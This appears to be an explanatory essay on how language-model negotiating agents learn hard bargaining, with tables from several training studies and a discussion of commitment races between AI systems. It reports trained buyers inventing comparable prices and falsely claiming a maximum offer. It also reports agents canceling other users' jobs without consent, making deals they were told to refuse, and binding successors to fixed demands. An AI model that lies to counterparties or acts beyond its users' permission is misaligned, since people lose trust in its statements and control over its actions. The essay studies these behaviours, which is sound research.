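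During the deadlock, the buyer came closest to behaving like a committed type. It argued for very low prices, the seller kept refusing, and many negotiations ended without a deal. The average reward stopped rising because many failures offset a few excellent deals. Training then moved the buyer away from this behavior, as the theory predicts when the partner often refuses.

This correction works only if the buyer still concedes sometimes. If all eight attempts at a product fail, they all earn zero and the program learns nothing, just as the gradient vanished in self-play when every result was the same. The deadlock lasted eight steps, or about 4,100 negotiations, and a developer who stopped training at step 20 would have had a buyer that failed far more often than the finished one.

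The other experiments show little sign of lasting deadlock. Hua and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters on six kinds of negotiation. In one of these, two players divide books, hats and balls, which they value differently. The model failed to reach a deal in 4.5 percent of games when trained only to imitate examples, and in 0.5 percent after reinforcement learning.

Tabacof and Joglekar trained four sizes of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to sell contracts. The buyers were GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, neither of which learned during training. The seller scored from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and −0.3 for no deal. The table shows how the sellers did against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, which they had not trained with.

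| Seller's parameters | Score before | Score after | Deal rate before | Deal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | 0.460 | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.518 | 99.7% | 100% |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.601 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.623 | 100% | 100% |

Tabacof and Joglekar trained these sellers with a learning rate three times the one they had originally chosen. At the original rate, the gains after a longer run ranged from almost nothing for the smallest model to 0.078 for the largest. They trained each version only once, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

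All four sellers in the table got better terms without failing noticeably more often. For the two larger models at the original rate, about nine tenths of the seller's gain came at the buyer's expense. At the higher rate, about half did, because those sellers also found contracts worth more to the two sides combined.

### Lower openings and larger concessions

A committed buyer would make the same offer in every round. Hua and colleagues report their buyer's average offers in a game based on the classified ads website Craigslist. They measure each offer relative to the listing price and a private target price given to the buyer. In one example, the listing price is 275 dollars and the target is 209. The average offers on that scale are as follows.

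| Buyer | Opening offer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 |
| After imitation | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 |
| After reinforcement learning | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 |

The fully trained buyer bargains hard. It raises its offer by almost 100 dollars over four rounds, compared with 27 dollars for the untrained buyer, but it starts so much lower that even its fourth offer is slightly below the untrained buyer's first. Its first three offers are also below those of the buyer trained only by imitation.

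The sellers trained by Tabacof and Joglekar also retreat from ambitious openings. Before training, the 12-billion-parameter model named specific terms in its first message in 2 percent of negotiations, and the 31-billion-parameter model did so in 26 percent. After training, they did so in 77 percent and nearly 100 percent. Those openings would have scored 0.74 and 0.76 for the seller if the buyer had accepted them unchanged, but the final deals scored about 0.13 less. These results don't establish that the openings caused the sellers' improvement, because the 4.5-billion-parameter model improved the most but opened with specific terms in only 21 percent of negotiations.

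Training made the models' language much firmer. Hua and colleagues found that it raised the share of messages with phrases such as "final offer" or "non-negotiable" from 3 to 23 percent in the Craigslist game, and from 2 to 43 percent in a game about the terms of a job. The Craigslist buyers also learned to cite prices of comparable goods. The game gave them no such information, so they made some of these prices up.

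Liu and colleagues give an example of how such a claim can win a better price. The buyer has 56 dollars to spend on a bottle of cologne that costs the seller 23.24. Before training, the buyer offers 50 dollars, is refused once, and then offers 56, announcing that this is its maximum. The seller accepts, and the buyer gets none of the surplus. After training, the buyer offers 10 dollars, then 25, then 30, and says "I can go no higher." The seller notes in its private reasoning that the buyer has capped its offer, and accepts. The buyer keeps 79 percent of the surplus.

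The buyer's claim was false, since it could have paid 26 dollars more. But the transcript can't show whether it would have, because the seller conceded first. The buyer would have earned the same reward whether it was about to offer 35 dollars or would never have raised its offer again. An opponent who took such claims at face value would probably overestimate how many committed agents it was meeting.

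In negotiations over several issues, the models learned to be firm on some and not others. In one of Hua and colleagues' games, two campers divide food, water and firewood. The untrained model might ask for all three packages of food and drop to one after a single refusal. The trained model says it needs at least two and gives up whatever it values least. In the job game, the share of deals in which the worker got its preferred workplace rose from 39 percent to about 70 percent. A minimum on one issue is weaker than commitment to an overall demand, because the agent can still accept less on the others.

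### How the reward counts a failure

Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and got a very different result from Liu and colleagues. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, had conducted with itself. They then went through reinforcement learning, negotiating against GPT-4.1 as a fixed opponent. The table shows how the 14-billion-parameter model did as a seller against GPT-4.1.

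| Stage | Deal rate | Share of surplus in completed deals |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97% | 39% |
| After imitation | 49% | between 51% and 68% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99% | 40% |

Imitation made the seller much more stubborn, and reinforcement learning then made it agree to almost everything again. The pattern was similar against o3-mini, a model not used in the training. The deal rate fell from 95 to 41 percent after imitation, then rose to 96 percent after reinforcement learning.

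Bergemann and colleagues trace this reversal to the reward. A profitable deal earned the seller its share of the surplus, while walking away or selling at a loss earned zero. Accepting a last offer therefore never earned the seller less than refusing it, even if the offer was below the seller's cost. The smaller model learned to make this mistake. In negotiations where no profitable deal existed, it sold at a loss to o3-mini 4 percent of the time before training, 0.25 percent after imitation and 6.5 percent after reinforcement learning.

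The 14-billion-parameter seller earned more when it became less stubborn. Before training, it earned 0.97 × 0.39, or about 0.38 of the available surplus per negotiation. After imitation, it earned at most 0.49 × 0.68, or about 0.33, because it lost many deals. After reinforcement learning, it earned 0.40.

But this doesn't explain what happened to the 8-billion-parameter model as a buyer. After imitation training, it closed 70 percent of its deals with GPT-4.1 and got 41 percent of the surplus in them, so it earned about 0.28 per negotiation. Reinforcement learning then lowered its share to 20 percent, so it would have earned only 0.20 per negotiation even if it had closed every deal.

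A different part of the reward may have contributed. The models lost up to a quarter of a point for accepting an offer worse than one they had already rejected. The safest way to avoid this penalty is to accept early, and the penalty can exceed the 0.18 in surplus share that the buyer had gained through imitation. More than half of the maximum reward also came from consistency and correct formatting rather than price.

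The four studies score failure differently.

| Study | Completed deal | No deal | Deal at a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Share of surplus | 0 | Down to −1 |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Share of surplus, plus points for format and consistency | 0, plus the same points | 0, plus the same points |
| Hua and colleagues, price games | Share of surplus | 0 | 0 |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | Value of the contract, from 0 to 1 | −0.3 | Cannot occur |

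The larger the penalty for no deal, the less it makes sense to hold out. Suppose an agent can accept 0.2 now or make one last demand for 0.8. If failure earns 0, the demand is worth making when its chance of success is above 25 percent. If failure earns −0.3, the chance must be above about 45 percent. This may be one reason nearly all of Tabacof and Joglekar's negotiations ended in a deal.

When refusing costs nothing, training can make an agent refuse more. In Hua and colleagues' calendar game, an agent arranges a meeting for someone who prefers some times to others. The worst available time scores 0, and so does having no meeting. Training lowered the share of games that ended with a meeting from 92 to 74 percent, but raised the share with the best possible time from 16 to 38 percent. The agent had agreed to the worst time in about 55 percent of games before this training, and did so in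 only about 9 percent afterwards. (The "before" figures come from a model already trained on the marketplace game.)

The calendar agent's refusals are not evidence of commitment, because it could refuse a bad time and still be offered a better one. They also show that an agent doesn't always accept more often when refusing and accepting the worst terms are equally good for it, though Bergemann and colleagues' sellers may have done so.

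The effect of imitation depends on the examples. It made Bergemann and colleagues' larger seller models much choosier, but it made Hua and colleagues' model softer in the camping game. The share of games in which that model conceded too much rose from 17 to 29 percent, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 14 percent.

### Against firmer opponents

An agent that learned only to exploit one partner might fail against others. Liu and colleagues therefore tested their buyer against GPT-5.4 and against a seller instructed to be stubborn and refuse almost every offer. The reward in the table is roughly the buyer's share of the surplus, with failures counted as zero.

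| Seller | Trained buyer: deal rate | Trained buyer: reward | GPT-5.4 buyer: deal rate | GPT-5.4 buyer: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model used in training | 92% | 0.77 | 92% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 0.41 | 91% | 0.18 |
| Told to be unyielding | 40% | 0.12 | 7% | under 0.03 |

Against GPT-5.4, the trained buyer lost more deals than a GPT-5.4 buyer would have, but still earned more than twice as much, a gain of 0.23 per negotiation. If the two sides' average earnings add up to the deal rate, the seller's average fell by 0.39, from about 0.73 to 0.34. Selection by the buyer's earnings would therefore favor the trained model, even though its extra toughness destroys about 0.16 of the surplus per negotiation.

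The unyielding seller is the closest thing to a test against a partner that never moves. Liu and colleagues report a share of 0.13 for the trained buyer and describe it as an average over completed deals. But with a deal rate of 40 percent, such an average would give a reward of only about 0.05, so the figure probably counts failed negotiations as zero. If so, the buyer kept about a third of the surplus in the deals it made, compared with 0.84 against its training partner. It evidently paid much higher prices when the seller was firmer, which a committed buyer would not do.

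The 60 percent of negotiations that failed are weak evidence about the buyer, because this seller had instructions to refuse almost any offer. Before training, the same buyer reached a deal in fewer than 1 percent of its negotiations with this seller, even though it offered more than its budget in 37 percent of them.

Bargaining habits also carried over between similar games. Training on the Craigslist game raised the score of Hua and colleagues' model in the marketplace game, which it had never trained on, from 0.17 to 0.49. Training on the marketplace game raised its Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.50, but training on the calendar game instead lowered that score to 0.17.

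### A seller that stopped conceding

One training run produced a seller that sometimes kept refusing until the negotiation ended. Tabacof and Joglekar retrained their smallest model at ten times the original learning rate, and its deal rate dropped from 94 to 88 percent. In the negotiations that failed, it repeated the same kind of refusal in all twelve turns and answered almost every offer with a counteroffer.

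A high reservation price can't explain this, because even the worst possible contract scored 0, while failure scored −0.3. The instructions told both sides to start converging from the sixteenth of the 24 turns, but the seller kept refusing for four more turns after that. However, the instructions did not say that the talks would end after 24 turns, so the seller could not have known which turn would be its last.

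Refusing helped the seller on average. Its completed deals scored 0.58, up from 0.47 before training, and its overall score rose from 0.42 to 0.47 despite the extra failures. But all of the gain came from negotiations with GPT-5.6-Terra, where its score rose by 0.112. Its score against Claude Sonnet 5 did not detectably change. Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that the seller had learned to exploit GPT buyers, since it had trained only with GPT models.

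A developer who looked only at the overall score might have chosen this seller. It scored 0.473, while the same model trained at the lower rate in the table above scored 0.460, a difference small enough to be chance.

This seller may meet the definition of a committed type, but that has not been established. More than 90 percent of its turns contained stray fragments of the code it used to submit offers, and over half began with "I appreciate". This suggests that it had stopped responding to the buyer. Telling the seller plainly that the buyer would not change its offer, and that the next turn was the last, would help show whether the seller was committed or unresponsive. Of the study's nine training runs, this seller's is the only one for which Tabacof and Joglekar report such refusals.

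### Encounters the experiments leave out

Each team trained its model against partners that usually gave way at some point, and no team tested two separately trained hard bargainers against each other. Liu and colleagues' buyer learned how far one particular seller would lower its price. A seller trained the same way would have learned how far one particular buyer would raise its offer. If the two met, each would have only six messages to discover that its expectation was wrong. Tabacof and Joglekar note that they did not test what happens when buyer and seller adapt to each other. They also did not compare their models with a simple program that makes one offer and waits.

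The nearest substitute is o3 negotiating with itself in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament. As a buyer, o3 reached a deal in 98 percent of its negotiations on average across five opponents, one of which was its own copy. Even if it always reached a deal with the other four, it must have done so with its copy at least about 90 percent of the time. The seller got 68 percent of the surplus in these deals. So two agents that both open aggressively can still agree most of the time, at least when both concede quickly and have the same habits. Two models from different developers would not have the advantage of shared habits.

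The experiments also did not vary the penalty for delay while a partner repeated one low offer. In most of these games, an agreement in the last round was worth as much as one in the first, so an agent could hold out until just before the deadline without penalty. Tabacof and Joglekar subtracted a small amount for long negotiations, never more than 0.05.

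## When stubborn agents fail to agree

Suppose two companies have each trained a hard bargainer, and the two agents meet to divide $10. Each demands $7. The outcome depends on how committed each agent is and how committed it believes the other to be.

### Three ways to lose money

If neither agent will ever take less than 7, there is no deal and the ten dollars are lost. This happens only when both agents are really committed, because a flexible agent would eventually accept 3. So it is rare when committed agents are rare.

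Commitment can also arise during the talks. In Dutta's model in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, two players make their demands first, and only then learn the penalty each would face for backing down. If accepting 3 dollars carries a penalty of 4 for each player, both stick to their demands and there is no deal.

Uncertainty alone can cause costly delay, even when both agents are flexible. Each may hold out because it thinks the other might be committed, and the money loses value while they wait.

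A party may also leave too soon, and again it need only believe that the other side is committed. Suppose the other side demands 8 dollars, and an agent can get 3 elsewhere. All amounts shrink by a tenth by the next round. If the agent stays for that round, a flexible opponent will agree to an even split, which gives the agent 4.50. If the opponent turns out to be committed, the agent leaves one round late with 2.70. The agent does best to leave at once if it puts the chance of commitment above 83 percent. If it overestimates that chance and leaves a flexible opponent, both sides lose a deal worth 4.50 to each.

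A limit on the number of rounds can end talks between agents that would have agreed later. If two flexible agents each have a 10 percent chance of conceding in each round and neither knows when the talks will end, 28 percent of their negotiations will still be undecided after six rounds. A developer who counted these as clashes between committed agents would greatly overestimate how common such clashes are.

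### Agreement at home, failure in cross-play

Agents can also fail to agree because they learned different customs. For example, two companies might put 70 and 30 dollars into a joint project and have to divide a surplus of 1. One group of agents has learned in training to split equally, and another to split in proportion to contributions. Every negotiation within a group succeeds, but agents from different groups can fail to agree in *cross-play*, where agents trained separately meet for the first time.

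| Agent for the company that put in 70 | Agent for the company that put in 30 | Demands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.5 + 0.5 | Deal |
| Proportional | Proportional | 0.7 + 0.3 | Deal |
| Proportional | Equal | 0.7 + 0.5 | No deal |
| Equal | Proportional | 0.5 + 0.3 | Deal, with 0.2 unclaimed |

If the two groups are equally common and roles are random, a quarter of all meetings end without a deal, even though both developers measured a deal rate of 100 percent.

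These agents need not be committed. Once every demand succeeds in training, an agent no longer gets any training in what to do after a refusal, so it may repeat its demand. The conflict between demands of 0.7 and 0.5 would do little harm if both agents were flexible and understood the situation. In Abreu and Gul's concession game, with equal patience and a 1 percent chance of commitment on each side, the agent demanding 0.7 would concede immediately 84 percent of the time, and the two would lose about 3 percent of the surplus on average.

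Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, ran cross-play experiments on small trained agents. In one game, two players repeatedly choose B or S and earn nothing in rounds where their choices differ. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. There is a case for either outcome, because both choosing B gives the larger total, while both choosing S is better for whoever is worse off.

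Agents trained with LOLA, the opponent-shaping method, learned to match their training partners in this game. But different runs of the same method settled on different choices, so agents from separate runs often failed to match each other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome, agents from separate runs cooperated.

In another game, played on a grid, the players can collect a shared coin only by stepping on it together, and it is worth more to one of them. Each player can also collect a coin of its own. Stastny and colleagues trained some agents to maximize the total reward, which means always taking the shared coin. They trained others to avoid inequality as well, which means sometimes letting the disadvantaged player take its own coin. All the agents punished partners they judged to be cheating. In the table, 0 means complete failure and 1 means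 the best result by either standard.

| First player's standard | Second player: total | Second player: equality | Second player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One mismatch scored 0.12, and the reverse pairing scored 0.92. This may be because, as in the joint project example, each agent claims more than the other's rule allows in the first pairing and less in the second. The agents also mistook some moves that followed the other standard for cheating, and punished them. Developers want this firmness because it protects an agent from being exploited, but here it contributed to the breakdown.

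Flexible agents, which accept either standard, switch when they notice that their partner is following the other one. Replacing one agent in the failing pair with a flexible one raises the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent is replaced. But a flexible agent follows its partner's standard whenever the partner knows only one. A developer who expects others to supply flexible agents therefore gains by supplying an inflexible one, as in the game of Chicken.

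Stastny and colleagues also derive a limit on what two firm agents can earn. In the game with B and S, suppose each player's policy is a best reply to a partner with the same standard. If the first player holds to B and the second to S, the first can average at most 2 and the second at most 1. If the first player could get more than 2 from a partner that holds to S, agreeing on S would not be a best reply to that partner. Together they average at most 3, compared with 4 or 5 if they agree.

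These agents were small networks that could not talk and knew each other's rewards exactly. Language models can explain their demands, and they have learned many of the same customs from human writing. In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, models from three developers usually reached a deal without having trained together. Haggling over a single price may be an easy case, though, because neither side knows the other's limit, so neither can point to a particular split as the fair one.

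### Four settings with separate agents

Language models that act for different people can also do badly together without any sign of commitment. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with teams in which each user had their own agent. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message each other.

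| What the users share | Team | Coordinator | A common problem in teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for computing jobs | 30% of the best possible value | 64% | Fewer agents act as the team grows |
| A queue for merging code before a deadline | 81% of the best possible value | 92% | Agents ignore which changes matter most |
| A full clinic calendar | 70.5% of cases handled | 84.3% | Agents avoid moving routine appointments |
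| A group order or booking | Honors a user's request about half as often as the coordinator | | Agents check out before reading messages |

The clinic's agents did not insist enough. To get an urgent patient seen in time, an agent had to move someone's routine appointment, but Opus 5 often booked a later day instead. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the agents three instructions, including never to accept an alternative to a same-day visit, the agents' success rate rose to 95.3 percent, well above the coordinator's.

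In the group orders, the request usually reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before checkout in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. From the outside, an agent that has not read a request looks the same as one that refuses it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honored the request in 73 percent of them, compared with 46 percent in reruns without the rule.

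Agents came closest to open conflict in the computing budget, where GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. The GPT and Qwen agents were taking what they wanted instead of holding out for a concession, and episodes with such interference usually scored higher.

The study did not test whether an agent would keep refusing a compromise it had read and understood, so it can't establish how common committed agents are. It does somewhat support the idea that a shared custom prevents failures. In the code queue, the team reached 97 percent of the best possible value when everyone knew the release manager's order of priority and a lead agent announced which change to drop.

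### When leaving beats giving in

A bargainer often has an *outside option*, something it can get by leaving the talks. Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, show that a good enough outside option removes the reason to imitate a committed type. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, each side must prefer an ordinary settlement to its outside option, and its outside option to what a committed opponent would leave it.

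Suppose two agents are dividing ten dollars. Committed agents demand 8, and flexible agents who know each other to be flexible settle for 5 each. Without outside options, two identical flexible agents both demand 8 and wait, and each can expect only 2 dollars. If each can instead leave and get 3 dollars, the surplus from agreement falls to 4 dollars, and no flexible agent will accept 2 from an opponent that seems committed. Seeming committed then brings at most 3 dollars, while admitting flexibility brings 5, so two flexible agents settle at once.

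An outside option makes commitment unprofitable, even though it doesn't make a committed agent give way. If a tenth of agents are committed, a flexible agent earns 4.80 on average, and a committed one earns no more than 3. An ordinary policy gradient responds to this difference without any beliefs about types, because demanding 8 earns less than demanding 5 when partners walk away from a demand for 8.

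An outside option protects a bargainer only against aggressive demands. If an agent asks for 6 of 10 dollars, a bargainer with an outside option worth 3 has no reason to leave, since accepting gives them 4. Fanning and Wolitzky note that bargainers tend to imitate moderate demands when they have many committed types to choose from, so the result matters most when there are only a few committed types and those types are greedy.

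AI agents could find alternatives quickly, but they also have to be willing to use them. None of the training studies described earlier rewarded an agent for selling to someone else. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, some models made deals they were instructed to refuse. An opponent would still gain by demanding 8 from such an agent. An agent's offers may also improve the other side's alternatives, for instance if a rival buyer sees a record of them. Compte and Jehiel (2004), in *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, find that concessions become gradual when a concession raises what the other side would get by leaving.

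### People leave too often

Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested the theory in a laboratory. Participants took turns making offers over a sum that shrank by 10 percent each round. In some sessions, a quarter of opponents were computers that always demanded 70 percent. The outside option was a third of the sum for each side, slightly more than the 30 percent the computer would leave.

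As predicted, the option reduced imitation. The share of participants who opened by demanding 70 percent fell from 45 to 13 percent, and the average delay between two people fell from 1.6 rounds to 0.3. But the total loss hardly changed. With the option available, pairs still lost 11 percent of the money, and more than four fifths of this loss came from people walking out.

Some participants left even when the offer was better than their outside option. Heggedal and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal splits, since leaving gave both sides the same amount. In sessions without computers, the outside option had no clear effect on opening demands. About a tenth of participants demanded more than two thirds with or without it. Participants may have needed a shared idea of what a stubborn opponent would demand before they could imitate one.

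An AI agent rewarded in money should learn not to walk away from an offer just because it seems unfair, but it may learn this slowly, like the responder in the ultimatum game. If its outside option is worth 3.33 dollars, rejecting an offer of 3.50 dollars costs it only 17 cents, so training could leave much of this habit in place.

### When the alternative is another stranger

In a market, a bargainer's outside option is usually a different partner, who may also be stubborn. Atakan and Ekmekci (2009) show in *Bargaining and Reputation in Search Markets* that the value of searching can then settle too low to discourage bargainers from imitating stubborn ones.

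Suppose 100 buyers and 100 sellers enter a market every day, and one of the buyers and two of the sellers are committed to demanding 0.7 of the surplus. If flexible traders dealt only with each other, 99 buyers would be looking for 98 sellers. Unmatched buyers would accumulate, and searching would become less valuable to buyers until they preferred to accept 0.3 from a committed seller. But then all 100 sellers could trade with flexible buyers, and there would be only 99 of those buyers. Some sellers would fail to find a flexible buyer and have to accept 0.3 from the committed one.

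Since traders on both sides sometimes yield to committed opponents, flexible traders on both sides gain by imitating committed ones. Each flexible trader can expect at most 0.3 of the surplus, so at least 0.4 of it is lost. The loss stays this large however few committed traders enter the market, but in a single negotiation between unequal bargainers it disappears as committed types become rare. In the published version of the paper, Atakan and Ekmekci (2014) conclude that access to the market makes the inefficiency worse.

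The outcome changes when one side outnumbers the other. If 120 sellers compete for 100 buyers, some sellers must eventually leave without a deal, and searching is worth almost nothing to them. Sellers then give way to buyers who demand 0.7, and all flexible buyers make that demand. The buyers get nearly 0.7 with little delay.

Faster search would not prevent the loss in a balanced market of AI agents, because the loss persists even when finding a new partner takes almost no time. The bargaining model assumes that traders meet at random and cannot recognize a committed opponent in advance. Better information might therefore reduce the loss: if agents had to prove which AI model they run on, others could avoid models known to be stubborn. The loss also depends on which demands committed agents make. Atakan and Ekmekci's main result allows one committed demand on each side, but in their working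 paper they find that an efficient equilibrium can exist when there is a finely graded range of committed demands.

### Why a mediator should sometimes stay silent

A mediator can suggest a deal but cannot impose one. *Mediation in reputational bargaining* (Fanning, 2019) studies a method that the American mediator John Dunlop described. Each side tells the mediator privately whether it would accept a compromise, and the mediator announces it only if both would. A side that is willing to compromise therefore doesn't have to reveal this to an opponent who refuses.

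In Abreu and Gul's setting, this method fails if the mediator follows it perfectly. Suppose both sides demand 7 dollars and the mediator proposes 5 each. If A accepts and hears nothing, A knows that B refused and concludes that B is probably committed. A then has more reason to concede, which would give B 7 dollars. A flexible B therefore does better by refusing.

Fanning shows that the mediator can help by sometimes staying silent when both sides have accepted a deal. Suppose a tenth of bargainers are committed, all flexible ones accept, and the mediator stays silent in 30 percent of the cases where it could announce a deal. After a silence, A puts the chance that B is committed at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 27 percent. If the mediator always announced deals, that chance would be 100 percent. A is therefore less inclined to give in, so B gains less by refusing.

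Fanning (2023) finds in *Optimal Dynamic Mediation* that the best mediator asks both sides at the start whether they are flexible, but waits before suggesting a deal. The mediator arranges deals between two flexible bargainers sooner than deals that involve a committed one, so a flexible bargainer who claims to be committed waits longer. When both sides are alike and care only about the average amount they receive, mediation improves on unmediated bargaining only if the probability of commitment is lower than the share that committed types demand. If they demand 70 percent, for example, a mediator can help as long as fewer than 70 percent of bargainers are committed. An arbitrator, who can impose an outcome, does better still, but must sometimes impose a failure to agree, which is hard to enforce if the two sides are free to resume talking.

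Software might suit this kind of mediation, since a program can follow a published rule about when to stay silent and keep each side's answer private. Training the mediator to maximize its deal rate would undermine the rule, because every deliberate silence would count as a missed deal. Kydd (2002) describes a related problem with human mediators. A mediator who only wants to prevent a war has a reason to tell each side that the other will fight, whether or not this is true, so neither side believes the warning. The bargaining agents would also have to interpret silence correctly. An agent that took every silence as proof that its opponent was committed would concede too early, and others would learn to exploit it.

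No mediator can get two agents to agree if both are truly committed to getting 7 dollars, because any division of the ten dollars would give at least one of them less than 7. The agents that learned equal and proportional splits may be easier to help. If each can follow the other's rule, a mediator might only have to name one of the two rules, much as the release manager did with the list for the agents in the code queue.

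## Races to commit first

A mediator cannot help once two agents have each committed to demanding 7 of the same 10 dollars, so any attempt to prevent the clash must come before they commit. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents may rush into such commitments because each gains by committing early, even though all would do better if everyone waited.

### The argument step by step

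The argument concerns agents that Kokotajlo calls "consequentialists". They choose entirely by expected results and don't care how their present options came about, for instance whether an opponent created them by bullying. For such agents, the race follows in four steps:

1. A commitment pays if the other side learns of it while it can still respond.
2. An agent that learns of a commitment gives way to it, because a clash would earn less.
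3. Each agent therefore gains by committing early, before it learns of anything it would have to give way to.
4. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may make incompatible demands.

The first step is Schelling's point about the house buyer's bet. The second step holds in a single game of Chicken, where yielding to an agent that insists earns 2 dollars and clashing with it earns nothing. Kokotajlo grants that the second step can fail when reputation matters. For example, someone who expects a bully to come back every day may refuse to hand over today's lunch money.

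The third step depends on the probability that the other agent has already committed. If waiting would bring an even split with an uncommitted opponent, committing blind in Chicken is better than waiting as long as that probability is below 60 percent, the figure from the random equilibrium. But if the agent expects an uncommitted opponent to commit next, waiting earns 2 dollars either way. Committing is then better up to a probability of 75 percent, so the fear of coming second makes agents accept a higher risk of a clash.

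The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example of the fourth step in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may bind their successors during this delay and discover too late that their demands conflict.

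Haste can also make the demands worse, because an agent that commits early has had less time to think about what to demand. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to be more prone to this than people, since they could bind themselves by altering their own code and could more easily prove that they had. But Kokotajlo describes these claims as "weakly held" and is not certain that the problem is big.

### What "first" means

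Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other by the time it decides, not on the date. Suppose that A binds itself in January and B binds itself in June without knowing anything about A. Neither came first in the relevant sense, and they can clash like Schelling's letter writers. A can even come second despite committing earlier, if it predicts in January what B will insist on and settles for the remainder, although B doesn't exist yet.

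An agent that predicts others well can therefore be at a disadvantage, because it foresees more commitments to give way to. It may prefer to commit before it predicts what the others will do.

Training fixes an agent's weights before the agent meets anyone, but this gives it the advantage of committing first only if the resulting policy is stubborn and the opponent can recognize that. The opponent would have to know which model it faces, how that model behaves after many refusals, and that the client's instructions haven't made it more flexible. If the two will deal with each other for years, the opponent must also expect the developer to keep the model in use, since the developer can undo the commitment by retraining.

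An opponent can also adapt to a commitment without knowing any of this, if it has trained against the committed agent or a similar one. A trained agent can therefore commit first by being among the agents its opponent trains against. A company whose stubborn agent is already in wide use when its rivals train their agents would have this advantage. If two companies train new agents at the same time, each against older models, neither company has the advantage, and their agents may clash.

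An ordinary policy gradient does not reward an agent for influencing what its opponents learn later. So the incentive to commit first applies to developers, who decide when to train an agent and against whom, and perhaps to agents that understand how training will change them.

### Yudkowsky's reply

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the second step. He argues that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent that seems committed, and that a sensible agent would not simply give way.

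*Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes the rule that Yudkowsky proposes instead. Suppose an even split of ten dollars is fair, but the demander asks for 6 dollars. The responder should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6, or 5 dollars, so it would have done better to ask for half. For a demand of *d* dollars, the acceptance rate has to be just under 5/*d*. The table shows the averages at that limit.

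| Demand | Acceptance rate | Demander's average | Responder's average | Average loss from refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| 7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| 8 | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| 9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

The rate for a demand of 8 is the threshold from the ultimatum game. Yudkowsky's responder refuses high demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. It avoids refusing more often because a high demand could be an honest mistake.

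Mikhail Samin extends the rule to threats in general in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. Refusing can't change the demand of an opponent whose behavior doesn't depend on the responder, like a stone with a threat written on it. Samin would apply the rule anyway, because others will throw more stones at responders that give in. A trained agent that cannot lower its demand is like the stone, and refusing it makes sense if its developer will notice the lost deals.

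The rule also works only if a refusal ends the talks. If a demander can ask for 9 dollars and fall back to 5 after a refusal, it averages 5/9 × 9 + 4/9 × 5, or about 7.22 dollars. In the discussion of the post, Samin suggests refusing until the other side stops improving its offer, and only then applying the rule. One reader objects that an opponent may have a legitimate reason to come back with a better offer, such as finding that its alternative is worse than it had hoped. The responder often can't tell such an offer from a tactic.

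### Would training produce this policy?

An ordinary policy gradient pushes the responder towards accepting, as it does in the ultimatum game, so Yudkowsky's rule can last through training only if demanders adapt before the responder does.

Suppose demanders choose between 5 and 6 dollars, and start by choosing each half the time. The responder accepts every demand for 5 and 82 percent of demands for 6, which is just within Yudkowsky's limit. A demand for 6 then earns 4.92 dollars on average, only 8 cents less than a demand for 5, so the demander has little reason to demand 6 less often. But the responder gains 4 dollars each time it accepts a demand for 6 instead of refusing.

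If both follow an exact policy gradient, the demander has to learn about 880 times as fast as the responder for demands of 6 to fall below 1 percent before the acceptance rate passes 5/6. If the responder starts by accepting only 70 percent of these demands, the demander has to learn only about 15 times as fast. Training easily undoes the original rule because the responder refuses so few of these demands under it. A responder that refuses more of them is more likely to keep refusing.

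Even when demanders learn fast enough, training doesn't tune the acceptance rate to the right value. A responder that starts by accepting 40 percent of demands for 6 will stay near that rate, like the slow responder in the ultimatum game. It will reject more than half of the demands made by honest mistake, most of which a responder following Yudkowsky's rule would accept.

A developer who compares complete policies over a long period could still find that the rule earns more. Against demanders that ask for 6 dollars, a responder that always accepts earns 4 dollars each time. One that follows the rule earns about 3.33 until the demanders adapt, and 5 afterwards, so it earns more overall if they adapt before 60 percent of the negotiations are over. Opponent-shaping methods with a long enough horizon could in principle find this advantage, and a developer could also write the rule into the agent's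 instructions. If neither the demanders nor their developers ever adapt, the gradient correctly favors accepting, because each refusal only loses money.

### When agents disagree about what is fair

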